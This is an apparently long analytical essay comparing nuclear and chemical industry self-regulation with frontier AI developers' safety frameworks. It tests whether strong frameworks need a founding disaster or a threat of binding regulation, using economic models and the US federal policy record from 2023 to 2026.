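# The threat of binding rules on frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026, and the strength of their safety frameworks

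## The founding-disaster claim and the rival explanation

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft usually count as well, though each law sets its own threshold. Since September 2023 many of these companies have published safety frameworks, policies in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and states what it will do if it finds them. METR, the organisation that introduced the idea, counted twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025 in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

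A framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. OpenAI, for example, promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting release in nine.

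No law required the first companies to write safety frameworks, so the frameworks are a form of industry self-regulation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes this as firms creating a set of governing rules and voluntarily abiding by them. Many scholars long thought such arrangements should rarely arise, because a firm that takes costly precautions pays for them alone but shares the benefit, a better reputation for the whole industry, with rivals that took none. Each firm therefore does better by leaving the precautions to others. Yet self-regulation exists in chemicals, nuclear power and shipping, and how those industries overcame this problem needs explaining.

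One explanation for why some industries regulate themselves effectively is that they had a disaster. In its strong form, this founding-disaster claim holds that an industry does so only after a catastrophe has frightened its members into it. The version in the literature tends to be milder. Barnett and King wrote that a sudden worsening of a shared problem is "often the catalyst" for a self-regulatory body, but they also mention hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development around the falls when damage to the scenery was still only a prospect. The best-known success, in nuclear power, does fit the strong claim.

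### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of what followed, draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes safety practice before the accident as appalling. The officials he spoke to remembered utilities working in isolation, with little interest in how others ran their reactors.

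The utilities changed course within weeks. In April their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, set up a committee of eight senior executives to direct the response, according to an industry speaker in a National Academies volume. *Industry response to Three Mile Island*, an article in the journal of the utilities' research institute, described the plan's three parts at the time: a centre for analysing reactor safety, a mutual insurance scheme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was formally established that December.

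INPO inspects its own members. By 2010 a typical inspection team had about twenty people, most of them on loan from the industry but none from the utility under inspection, and they spent two weeks at the plant. Each plant got a grade from one to five. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the utilities in a closed room and told them every plant's grade, and an executive with a four had to explain himself on the spot. There is money behind the embarrassment too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and that INPO's findings feed into the premiums. (Trout works for a company that insures AI products, so he has an interest in the comparison he goes on to draw.)

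INPO also had to show that it could punish a company. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. Eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO orchestrated the removals by passing damaging information to the NRC.

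Most observers consider INPO a success, though the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized some of its inspections as too lenient and has asked whether a body that depends on industry money can be impartial. INPO still operates, and it worked with the NRC to prepare the agency's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

INPO's founding chairman explained why competitors who had ignored each other for years submitted to this, in a remark that gave Rees's book its title: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." An accident at the worst-run plant in the country would hurt all the utilities. This seems to support the founding-disaster claim directly, because they had known in principle that a core could melt but acted on it only after one did.

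The threat to the utilities came partly from public fear and the market, where their share prices dropped after the accident, and partly from the government. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, recommended a new regulatory agency with strict standards and said that a company without demonstrated competence should not qualify for an operating licence. In the same recommendations, it told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and named INPO as a possible body to do this. According to the U.S. Congress record, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee opened a hearing on the commission's report on 31 October, which he called the first joint hearing of the main nuclear safety committees of both houses.

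The utilities set up their committee in April and had INPO under way before the commission reported, so they were not obeying a recommendation. But they could see one coming, because the President had appointed the commission within weeks of the accident. Utility executives would have joined INPO in the same month whether they feared another meltdown or the NRC, so neither the timing nor anything else in the case shows which fear motivated them.

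The chemical industry's history has the same defect. It launched its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, after the leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, but accidents since the 1970s had already led to demands for stricter regulation. The programme also suggests that a disaster may not be enough to make self-regulation work. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used it as an example of how hard self-regulation is to maintain when nobody can punish firms that fall short. Barnett and King later found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. This helped the industry, but they noted that researchers studying several such self-regulatory bodies had found no evidence that members behaved less harmfully.

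### The threat view

The rival explanation, the threat view, is that strong self-regulation comes from regulatory threat, meaning the prospect of binding rules as a company sees it. The founding-disaster claim treats that threat as background. On the threat view, disasters matter because they usually create this threat. Industries write rules for themselves when they believe someone else is about to impose them, and they keep those rules as long as they believe this.

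The view has respectable but somewhat indirect support. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on research into Responsible Care, describes effective programmes as using "the threat of governmental regulation" or pressure from nongovernmental organisations to discipline members. Campaigners may therefore be able to impose discipline without a legislature. On nuclear power, Trout cites a 1997 article by Neil Gunningham and Rees himself for the argument that a perennial threat of more regulation is crucial to maintaining INPO's regime. The Peach Bottom affair fits this argument, since the power to close the plant lay with the NRC.

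INPO could have needed a meltdown to get started and still have needed the NRC ever since, so its continuing need for the NRC doesn't count against the founding-disaster claim. Evidence against that claim would have to come from an industry that faced the threat of binding rules without having had a disaster.

### Mediator or confounder

People who make this objection often say that regulatory threat "confounds" the link between disaster and self-regulation. The word can mean two different things, which lead to different expectations about AI.

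The threat view usually describes a chain in which the accident raises the threat of regulation, and the threat changes what companies do. The threat is then a mediator, the step through which the accident has its effect. It is not a confounder, which would have to influence both the accident and the companies' response, because the prospect of new rules did not cause the valve to stick at Three Mile Island. The accident is still a real cause of INPO, but a replaceable one. Anything else that raised the threat as much, such as a determined committee chairman or a persuasive bill, should have a similar effect, and an accident that left officials unmoved should have little.

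Public alarm about a hazard could truly confound the link between the threat of rules and companies' conduct. It could lead legislators to draft bills and also lead companies to write safety policies, because their customers, investors and engineers share the alarm. Bills and policies would then appear together, and an outside observer might well conclude that the bills had produced the policies, when alarm had produced both.

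In an industry that faces a threat of regulation but has had no disaster, both structures predict that self-regulation will get stronger as alarm and threat rise together. Their predictions differ when the threat changes but the alarm doesn't. For example, an election might bring in a government hostile to regulation while the public and the engineers remain as worried as before. Companies should then start to soften their promises if threat is the mediator, but leave them unchanged if alarm was driving everything. The strong form of the founding-disaster claim predicts that the promises would never have become strong in the first place, whatever the legislature did.

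These structures can mix. People also learn things from a disaster that they can't learn from a bill. The Three Mile Island commission asked the industry to gather and analyse operating experience from every plant, and INPO had an accident to learn from. An industry that faces the threat of binding rules but has had no accident has a motive to regulate itself but lacks much of the knowledge to do it well. It may be better at promising tests and publishing procedures than at knowing which precautions work.

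### Four parts of a threat

"Threat" is too loose a word to compare with anything until it has parts. Four seem necessary.

*Likelihood* is the chance that a binding rule will pass and take effect soon enough to matter to the company. *Cost* is what the rule would require beyond what the company already does. *Enforcement* is who would check compliance and what they could do about a violation. The NRC can revoke a licence, which ends a nuclear operator's business, whereas a modest fine would matter little to a company that spends billions on computing. *Coverage* is whether the rule would apply to the company, given its size, its location and the models it trains.

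The threat is closer to the product of these parts than to their sum. A law that is certain to pass but that nobody will enforce is hardly a threat, and neither is a strict bill with no chance of passing. The number of bills is therefore a poor measure of the threat. Coverage is also useful because a rule that applies to only some developers puts developers under different pressure at the same time.

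Cost is the most difficult of the four parts to judge, because a company may want the rule. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on outside testing of frontier models before release and on a body able to limit access to dangerous ones. All three preferred a single set of American rules to a patchwork of state laws or rival national regimes. Such a rule might cost a leading developer less than it costs its rivals, or less than the state laws it would replace. The four parts are only inputs to the economic models needed to work out how a threat changes a company's calculations and when the company benefits from acting first.

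Regulatory threat is a matter of what a company expects, so outsiders cannot observe it directly. Votes, vetoes, penalties and legal thresholds are public and are the best evidence of what the company expects, but they are indirect.

### Why 2023 to July 2026 is a test, and a weak one

These years are useful because the threat of binding rules changed while no disaster occurred. In March 2025, amid reports of plans to dismantle the US government's AI Safety Institute, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still writing about a large-scale AI disaster as a hypothetical. In December 2025, Trout wrote that no rare and severe AI accident of the kind experts warn about had yet occurred. The record for AI begins with the first safety framework, and because the frameworks have dates and version numbers, a reader can compare editions to see which promises got stricter and which disappeared. Barnett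 and King complained that researchers who study self-regulation tend to lack a record from before an institution existed, so they look at the finished institution and guess what problem it must have solved.

July 2026 is a sensible end point for the period studied. Axios reported that month that fears about cyberattacks had already led US officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers disclosed security incidents in the following weeks, so accidents and the threat of regulation coincided again, as in 1979.

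The comparison is still weak, mostly for reasons that reading the frameworks more carefully would not fix. It covers one industry of about a dozen companies, which are not independent observations. They read each other's frameworks, and many of them signed the same commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They also face many of the same legislatures at the same time, so when several soften a promise in one season, that may be closer to one event than to several. Other things changed over the same years, above all the intensity of competition and the abilities of the models, and either could change a framework without any pressure from a legislature. The frameworks also did not stay voluntary throughout the period. California's SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and a document that a company must publish by law is no longer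 clean evidence of self-regulation.

Strong frameworks without an AI disaster would not quite refute the claim that disasters are needed, because developers may have learned from disasters in other industries. AI executives know about the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for example. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI developers from nuclear power and aviation, and Trout argues that nothing prevents the AI industry from organising before it has an accident instead of after.

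Defenders of the founding-disaster claim have a better reply, which is that safety frameworks are the wrong thing to look at. INPO is a shared body that inspects its members and can help to end careers, whereas a safety framework is one company's description of its own intentions. The nearest thing AI has to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which, according to Lawfare, every major developer except xAI belongs. Membership is voluntary, the Forum has no statutory authority, and Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. On this reading, the claim has already been tested, because several years of shifting threat without a disaster have produced a dozen policies and no inspectorate. Defenders of the threat view can answer that the threat was never nearly as strong as the one the utilities faced in 1979, when a regulator could already close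 their plants. Whether that answer is fair depends on how strong the threat to AI developers became in each place and for each company.

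## How a threat of regulation changes what companies promise

During the 1990s, governments signed hundreds of voluntary agreements in which companies promised to pollute less. Economists wanted to know why a company would spend money on a clean-up that no law required. Sometimes customers would pay more for a cleaner product, but often the company faced the threat of a costly rule. German energy companies made their promises under threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms made theirs under threat of a tax on packaging (Dawson and Segerson 2003, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*). Economists' models of these agreements are about factories, but most of the reasoning applies to any company facing such a threat.

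### Bargaining over a law

The standard model comes from *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) and an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In the model, a regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how much the company will clean up. The legislature passes no law if they reach an agreement, and imposes one with some probability if they don't.

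In a simplified model, a company that cares only about expected costs will accept voluntary measures that cost up to p times C, where p is the probability that the law passes and C is the cost of complying with it. If the measures would cost more than that, the company would rather risk the law.

Suppose a rule would cost an AI developer $100 million and p, its chance of passing, is 0.6. The developer would then spend up to $60 million on voluntary measures to remove the threat of the rule. If an election cuts p to 0.2, that limit falls by two thirds, to $20 million, even though the text of the bill and the danger from the models haven't changed.

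The $60 million is the most the developer would agree to spend, and it may spend much less. The regulator has a 0.4 chance of ending up with nothing, so it also has reason to settle for less than the law would deliver. But a company that can choose its own methods may do the same job more cheaply than a law would allow. If the developer could achieve the full aim of the $100 million rule for $60 million, it would be willing to do so at p = 0.6. Segerson and Miceli show that, for a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that the amount of clean-up in it depends on the probability of legislation. If that probability is high enough, the clean-up can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

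Of the four parts of a threat, likelihood is p, and the other three all affect C. C is zero for a developer that the rule doesn't cover, however strict the rule is. A developer that expects lax enforcement and small fines might estimate the cost of the same rule at $30 million instead of $100 million. At p = 0.6, it would then accept only $18 million of voluntary measures.

This model requires someone who can call off the law in exchange for a promise. An agency that writes its own rules can do that, but a legislature mostly can't, because if a committee chairman withdraws a bill, another member can reintroduce it the next year, or a legislator in another state can introduce it there. American AI developers have rarely faced an official who could remove the whole threat, so a model without a bargain is often more realistic for them.

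### Forestalling a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the threat of a law can lead a company to regulate itself without any negotiation. In the model, a law becomes possible when consumers campaign for it, which takes time and money. A company can discourage them by voluntarily giving them some of what they would have won. If the remaining gain is too small to justify the effort, they don't campaign. The idea comes from theories of how an established firm keeps competitors out of its market, but here the company deters its opponents by making them better off.

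Voluntary effort then has value only as far as it lowers p. With the hypothetical $100 million rule, safety work that lowers the chance of passage from 0.6 to 0.2 saves the developer $40 million in expected costs, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Work that lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.90 saves only $5 million. A developer that sees the law as nearly certain may therefore cut back its voluntary effort, even though, at a 0.95 chance of passage, it would pay up to $95 million to bargain the law away if it could.

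The drop in effort near the end depends on the assumption that a company can do little about a law that is nearly certain. If a new safety policy could still stop the bill at that stage, it would be very valuable to the company. But late in a legislative fight most votes are usually settled, and few legislators will change their minds because a company has published a document. There is also little to gain when a law is very unlikely, since removing a 5% chance of a $100 million cost is worth $5 million at most. Efforts to forestall a law should therefore be strongest while the bill could go either way.

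Forestalling a law can also mean making it milder. Suppose the rule has a 0.9 chance of passing whatever the developer does, but by publishing its policy the developer persuades the drafters to base the rule on its existing practices. If this lowers the developer's cost from $100 million to $60 million, the expected saving is $36 million, far more than it could save by trying to make the rule less likely to pass. A developer that expects the law to pass may also start complying early, because hiring a testing team takes months. So a nearly certain law can still lead developers to make new promises, but these should stay close to what the law will require, without exceeding it.

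### Rivals, lobbyists and several legislatures

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews threat-based schemes separately from those that rely on market rewards or government money, because threats raise problems of their own. One is that a legislature usually threatens a whole industry, so a company escapes the law even if it leaves the work of cutting pollution to a rival.

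Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. A regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both factories $4 a unit unless they do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 units, pays no tax and keeps $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 units and keeps $84, while the other changes nothing and keeps $100.

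If its rival volunteers, a factory keeps $100 by doing nothing and $96 by volunteering too, so it does nothing. If its rival does nothing, it keeps $84 by making the whole cut itself and $64 under the tax, so it makes the cut. In the stable outcome, therefore, one factory makes the whole cut. The industry meets the target but gives up more profit on the clean-up itself than it would under the tax, because one factory makes expensive cuts while the other makes none. In the model with many companies, a group of volunteers generally meets the target and the rest free-ride. This can fail if the target is harder. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, a lone volunteer keeps $36, the same as under the tax, so it is also stable for neither factory to act.

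If AI developers respond to a threat in the same way, their safety frameworks should be uneven, and a company with a poor one may have judged that its rivals will do enough to placate the legislature. But the example depends on pollution adding up, so that one factory's extra cut makes up for the other's excess, and safety at AI companies mostly doesn't work that way. If one developer tests its models twice as carefully, a careless competitor's model is as dangerous as before, so the extra testing shouldn't reassure a legislator who worries about the worst developer. Careful companies would then have to get the careless ones to improve, as the utilities did through INPO, or accept that the law will come. Segerson and Miceli also found that free riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several companies.

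Companies can also reduce the threat by lobbying legislators directly. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, drops the assumption that p comes from outside the model and makes it the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. If $20 million of safety work and $5 million of lobbying would each reduce the chance of the invented rule from 0.6 to 0.2, a company that cares only about money will choose the lobbying. Its expected cost from the rule is then only $20 million, so it also has less reason to do safety work. Lobbying and safety work can also support each other, because a lobbyist can cite a published safety framework as evidence that a law is unnecessary.

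Voluntary agreements can be useful even when companies lobby the legislature. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied the case in which the polluter lobbies and the agreement is not legally binding. The agreement never achieves the best outcome for society, but it leads to a more efficient level of clean-up than legislation would, because lobbying weakens the law.

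Lobbying complicates any test of the threat view because companies influence the level of the threat. If developers lobby successfully against a bill and then weaken their frameworks, that sequence is consistent with the threat view. But the developers may also have wanted fewer constraints of any kind for another reason, such as a faster competitor, and both opposed the bill and weakened their frameworks as a result.

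The existence of a voluntary scheme is, by itself, weak evidence of a strong threat of regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that schemes in which the government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition prevents a tax. Companies can also join for the rewards. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, through which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut releases of toxic chemicals. The EPA promised members "no relief from normal enforcement attention", but in a later scheme it openly offered less frequent reporting and more flexible permits. When AI companies sign a pledge at a government's invitation, the government may be ready to legislate if necessary, or it may have no stronger option than the pledge.

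Frontier developers also face several legislatures at once, which affects how much they gain by trying to prevent any one rule. Suppose two jurisdictions are considering the same rule, which would cost a company $100 million, and complying with one means complying with both. If the rules have independent chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 0.96. Reducing the second chance from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers this only to 0.92, which saves the company an expected $4 million. If the second legislature were the only one, the same reduction would save $40 million. It would also save $40 million if the two rules required different work, because their costs would add up, but the developer would then have an even stronger reason to seek federal preemption, which could remove many state threats with one mild law.

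Because several governments can threaten a developer with regulation, the total threat may stay nearly the same when the threat from one of them collapses. A developer that then kept all its promises would not contradict the view that the threat of regulation shapes what companies promise. Defenders of this view can nearly always point to another legislature to explain such a case, so a fair test has to settle in advance which rules applied to which company and when.

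### Evidence from other industries

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They couldn't observe companies' expectations about new laws, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy. When more citizens belong to such groups, a campaign for a law is easier to organise, which makes the threat more credible. They found that a greater threat, measured this way, led companies to reduce their releases.

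This is the most direct evidence for the threat view, but it uses membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the chance of a law. Members also buy things, hold shares and live near chemical plants, and some work at them. Membership therefore measures public alarm, the possible confounder, at least as well as it measures the chance of a law. The study shows that companies respond to outside pressure, but it can't show that the threat of legislation was the part that mattered.

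*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* uses a good deal of data to examine a separate question, whether companies that join a self-regulatory scheme go on to behave better. It studies Responsible Care, which the chemical industry's American trade association adopted in 1989. The scheme consisted of ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, which set out what a company should do but not what results it had to achieve. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", for example, but each decided how much to reduce. They graded their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

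King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that US law requires. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were dirtier than their peers. They also tended to be larger than other firms, more dependent on chemicals and better known, as measured by whether business students recognised their names.

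After joining the programme, members improved no faster than firms that had never joined. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. The researchers were therefore wary of saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 the non-members, not the members, sped up their improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them with less room to improve.

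*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the ways such programmes fail, and Responsible Care seems to have had at least two of these problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, the worst performers join to benefit from the other members' reputation. In moral hazard, a company makes less effort after joining because outsiders have stopped looking closely.

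The chemical industry met every condition of the founding-disaster claim. It had a catastrophe at Bhopal, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry responded with a detailed set of promises, which had no measurable effect on members' pollution. King and Lenox contrasted this with nuclear power, where INPO had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. They cautioned that theirs was a single case, and the nuclear industry also differed in having fewer companies and less competition.

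The programme later changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". If the report is right, academics supplied some of the outside scrutiny the programme had lacked, using public emissions data for which AI has no equivalent.

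*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is harder to reconcile with the threat view. It examines when US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

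The facilities that promised under threat were worse at keeping their promises. Short and Toffel attribute this to motivation: a manager who chooses to regulate his plant may come to see it as the right thing to do, while one who has been threatened needs to do only enough to make the threat go away. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a short account of the research for a general audience, attributes the effect to regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Selection could explain part of it, since regulators probably threaten the plants they already distrust. The researchers looked at compliance history separately, but a regulator may know things about a plant that its record doesn't show.

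This finding suggests that a threat's likelihood and cost, which lead a company to make promises, may do little to make it keep them. That is consistent with the claim that threats produce promises. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because these facilities were already subject to a binding law and were threatened with punishment under it, whereas most threats to AI developers have been of laws that did not yet exist. If anything, AI developers are less likely to keep their promises, because most of those promises have not been subject to inspection as the factories were.

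Promises can still be informative. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinized them less. But both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records, so a regulator could take a promise seriously if it came from one of those. Frontier developers have short histories, and before the first AI safety laws they had little to comply with.

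### Five predictions about safety frameworks

The threat view, as developed in these models and studies, implies five predictions about safety frameworks. The founding-disaster claim is less specific, because its defenders have mostly written about what happens after an accident. The right-hand column below lists what a consistent believer in its strong form would expect of an industry that has not had an accident.

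| | Threat view | Founding-disaster claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | Promises get stronger after the threat rises and weaker after it falls. | Promises stay weak until a disaster, whatever legislatures do. |
| 2. Companies | Companies that are more exposed to the rule promise more. | Exposure to a rule makes little difference. |
| 3. Content | Promises resemble the rule under discussion. | Promises describe what companies already do or can do cheaply. |
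| 4. After a law passes | Promises that go beyond the law's minimum shrink. | Little changes, because companies had promised little beyond the minimum. |
| 5. Performance | Promises outrun performance where nobody checks. | The same, until a disaster makes companies inspect one another. |

Timing is the clearest way to tell the two views apart, but the two models behind the timing prediction differ in detail. If companies are bargaining a law away, their promises should keep growing until the law passes. If they are forestalling it, their promises should peak while the outcome is in doubt and may shrink once it is nearly settled. A framework that gets stronger during a close fight over a bill fits both models. Changes will also lag, because a company needs months to write a serious policy. Since the old text is public, journalists will notice a deleted promise, so a company that wants to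 retreat may prefer to add conditions or make its wording vaguer.

The second prediction has some support from the chemical industry, where the larger and more visible firms joined Responsible Care. The pattern is similar across industries. In a National Academies volume, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and the government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. This counts somewhat against the founding-disaster claim, because an industry can have such a reputation without a catastrophe. A difference between large and small AI developers would prove little, though, because large companies attract more regulation and can also afford more people to write policies. Comparing companies of similar size, only one of which falls under a given law, would give better evidence.

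A company's promises may resemble a bill because the company copied the bill to forestall it, or because legislators copied the company's policy, the only worked example they had. The dates usually show which came first, but not whether the company published its policy in the hope that legislators would copy it, which would also be an attempt to forestall regulation.

The fourth prediction follows from the forestalling model, because once a law has passed, p is 1 and companies have nothing left to prevent. Some companies have written an end point into their promises. In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, leading AI developers said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. But a law rarely ends the threat of further law, and INPO has gone on inspecting nuclear plants for decades in an industry with a powerful federal regulator.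 Promises beyond the legal minimum should therefore shrink only to the extent that companies believe further law is unlikely.

Those White House commitments also provide an early test of the fifth prediction. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories was meeting them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

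The low scores seem to fit the threat view, since nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, but they measure only what companies disclose. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping commitments without publishing evidence. The scores therefore show only that outsiders could not check whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues also found that some commitments made little sense for some signatories. For example, companies that largely don't develop models promised to secure model weights.

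*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing to develop AI for a large prize. In each round, a company can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two would be better off if both took precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above about 33%, but competition drives them to skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78%. Between those figures, voluntary pledges greatly increase safety in the model, provided that the other company or an outside institution punishes companies that break their pledges. Companies that decline to pledge are not punished.

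In the model of Han and colleagues, the penalty is for breaking a promise. A threatened law instead puts pressure on companies that have promised too little, and a company can relieve that pressure by publishing a document. The threat gives the company a reason to promise generously but no particular reason to keep its word, unless the law that eventually passes holds it to what it wrote. Both the threat view and the founding-disaster claim therefore predict a gap between promises and performance in an industry that has had neither inspectors nor a catastrophe, so finding one among AI developers would not help to choose between them.

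## The US federal government, 2023 to July 2026

In the spring of 2023 Congress had no AI safety bill near a vote, though some members and parts of the industry wanted one. That May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would favour an agency to license the most powerful models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law, but it never came to a vote. A licensing requirement would have been costly and carried a severe sanction, because a developer without a licence could not operate.

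On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Companies couldn't be fined just for breaking these promises, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a false public promise might count as deception. The administration announced the same day that it was drafting an executive order, which it issued three months later, and that it would pursue legislation. The companies therefore signed knowing that rules were on the way, much as in the bargaining model, except that the administration didn't offer to drop any planned rules in return.

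### A duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructs federal agencies, but one section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing or planning a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Researchers estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty applied mainly to models that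 companies had not yet built.

A developer had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people look for ways to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order required only the results of any red-teaming the company had already done on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication. The developer didn't have to pass any test, and nothing in the section let Commerce delay a release.

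The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would have little effect on an AI company, though the prison term might concern its executives more.

The reporting duty was easy to meet, and the larger threat was the further rules that might follow. The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Secretary then had to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training and release of models, including requirements for safety evaluations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

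Any president can revoke an executive order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. From then on, the threat of binding federal rules depended largely on the November election. Donald Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It put no duties on developers, and directed officials to review everything the Biden administration had done under the old order and undo whatever hindered American dominance in AI.

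Developers lost only a light reporting duty, but their expectations must have changed much more, because officials who had promised to remove rules replaced officials who had been working towards them. This is the closest federal policy came to the case that separates the threat view from an explanation based on public alarm, since the threat fell for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous the models were. However, only the federal part of the threat fell, and the date is unclear because companies could have started to discount federal rules in November, or in the summer if they expected Trump to win.

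### Preemption with and without a federal standard

The federal government was unwilling to regulate, so binding rules in the US came mainly from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Much of the federal debate over AI in these months was about whether to preempt state laws.

Preemption can lower or raise the total threat to a developer, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with one state's law costs a developer $20 million, and that a second state has an even chance of passing a law that would cost another $100 million. The developer's expected cost is $70 million. If Congress displaces both laws and requires nothing itself, the expected cost falls to zero. A federal standard that costs $40 million would also lower it, but one that costs $90 million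 would raise it, even though the developer would have only one law to follow.

A preemption bill can also matter without passing. A developer that thinks the bare version has a 30% chance of passing expects to pay $49 million instead of $70 million. State legislators may decide that a law Congress could soon override isn't worth fighting for.

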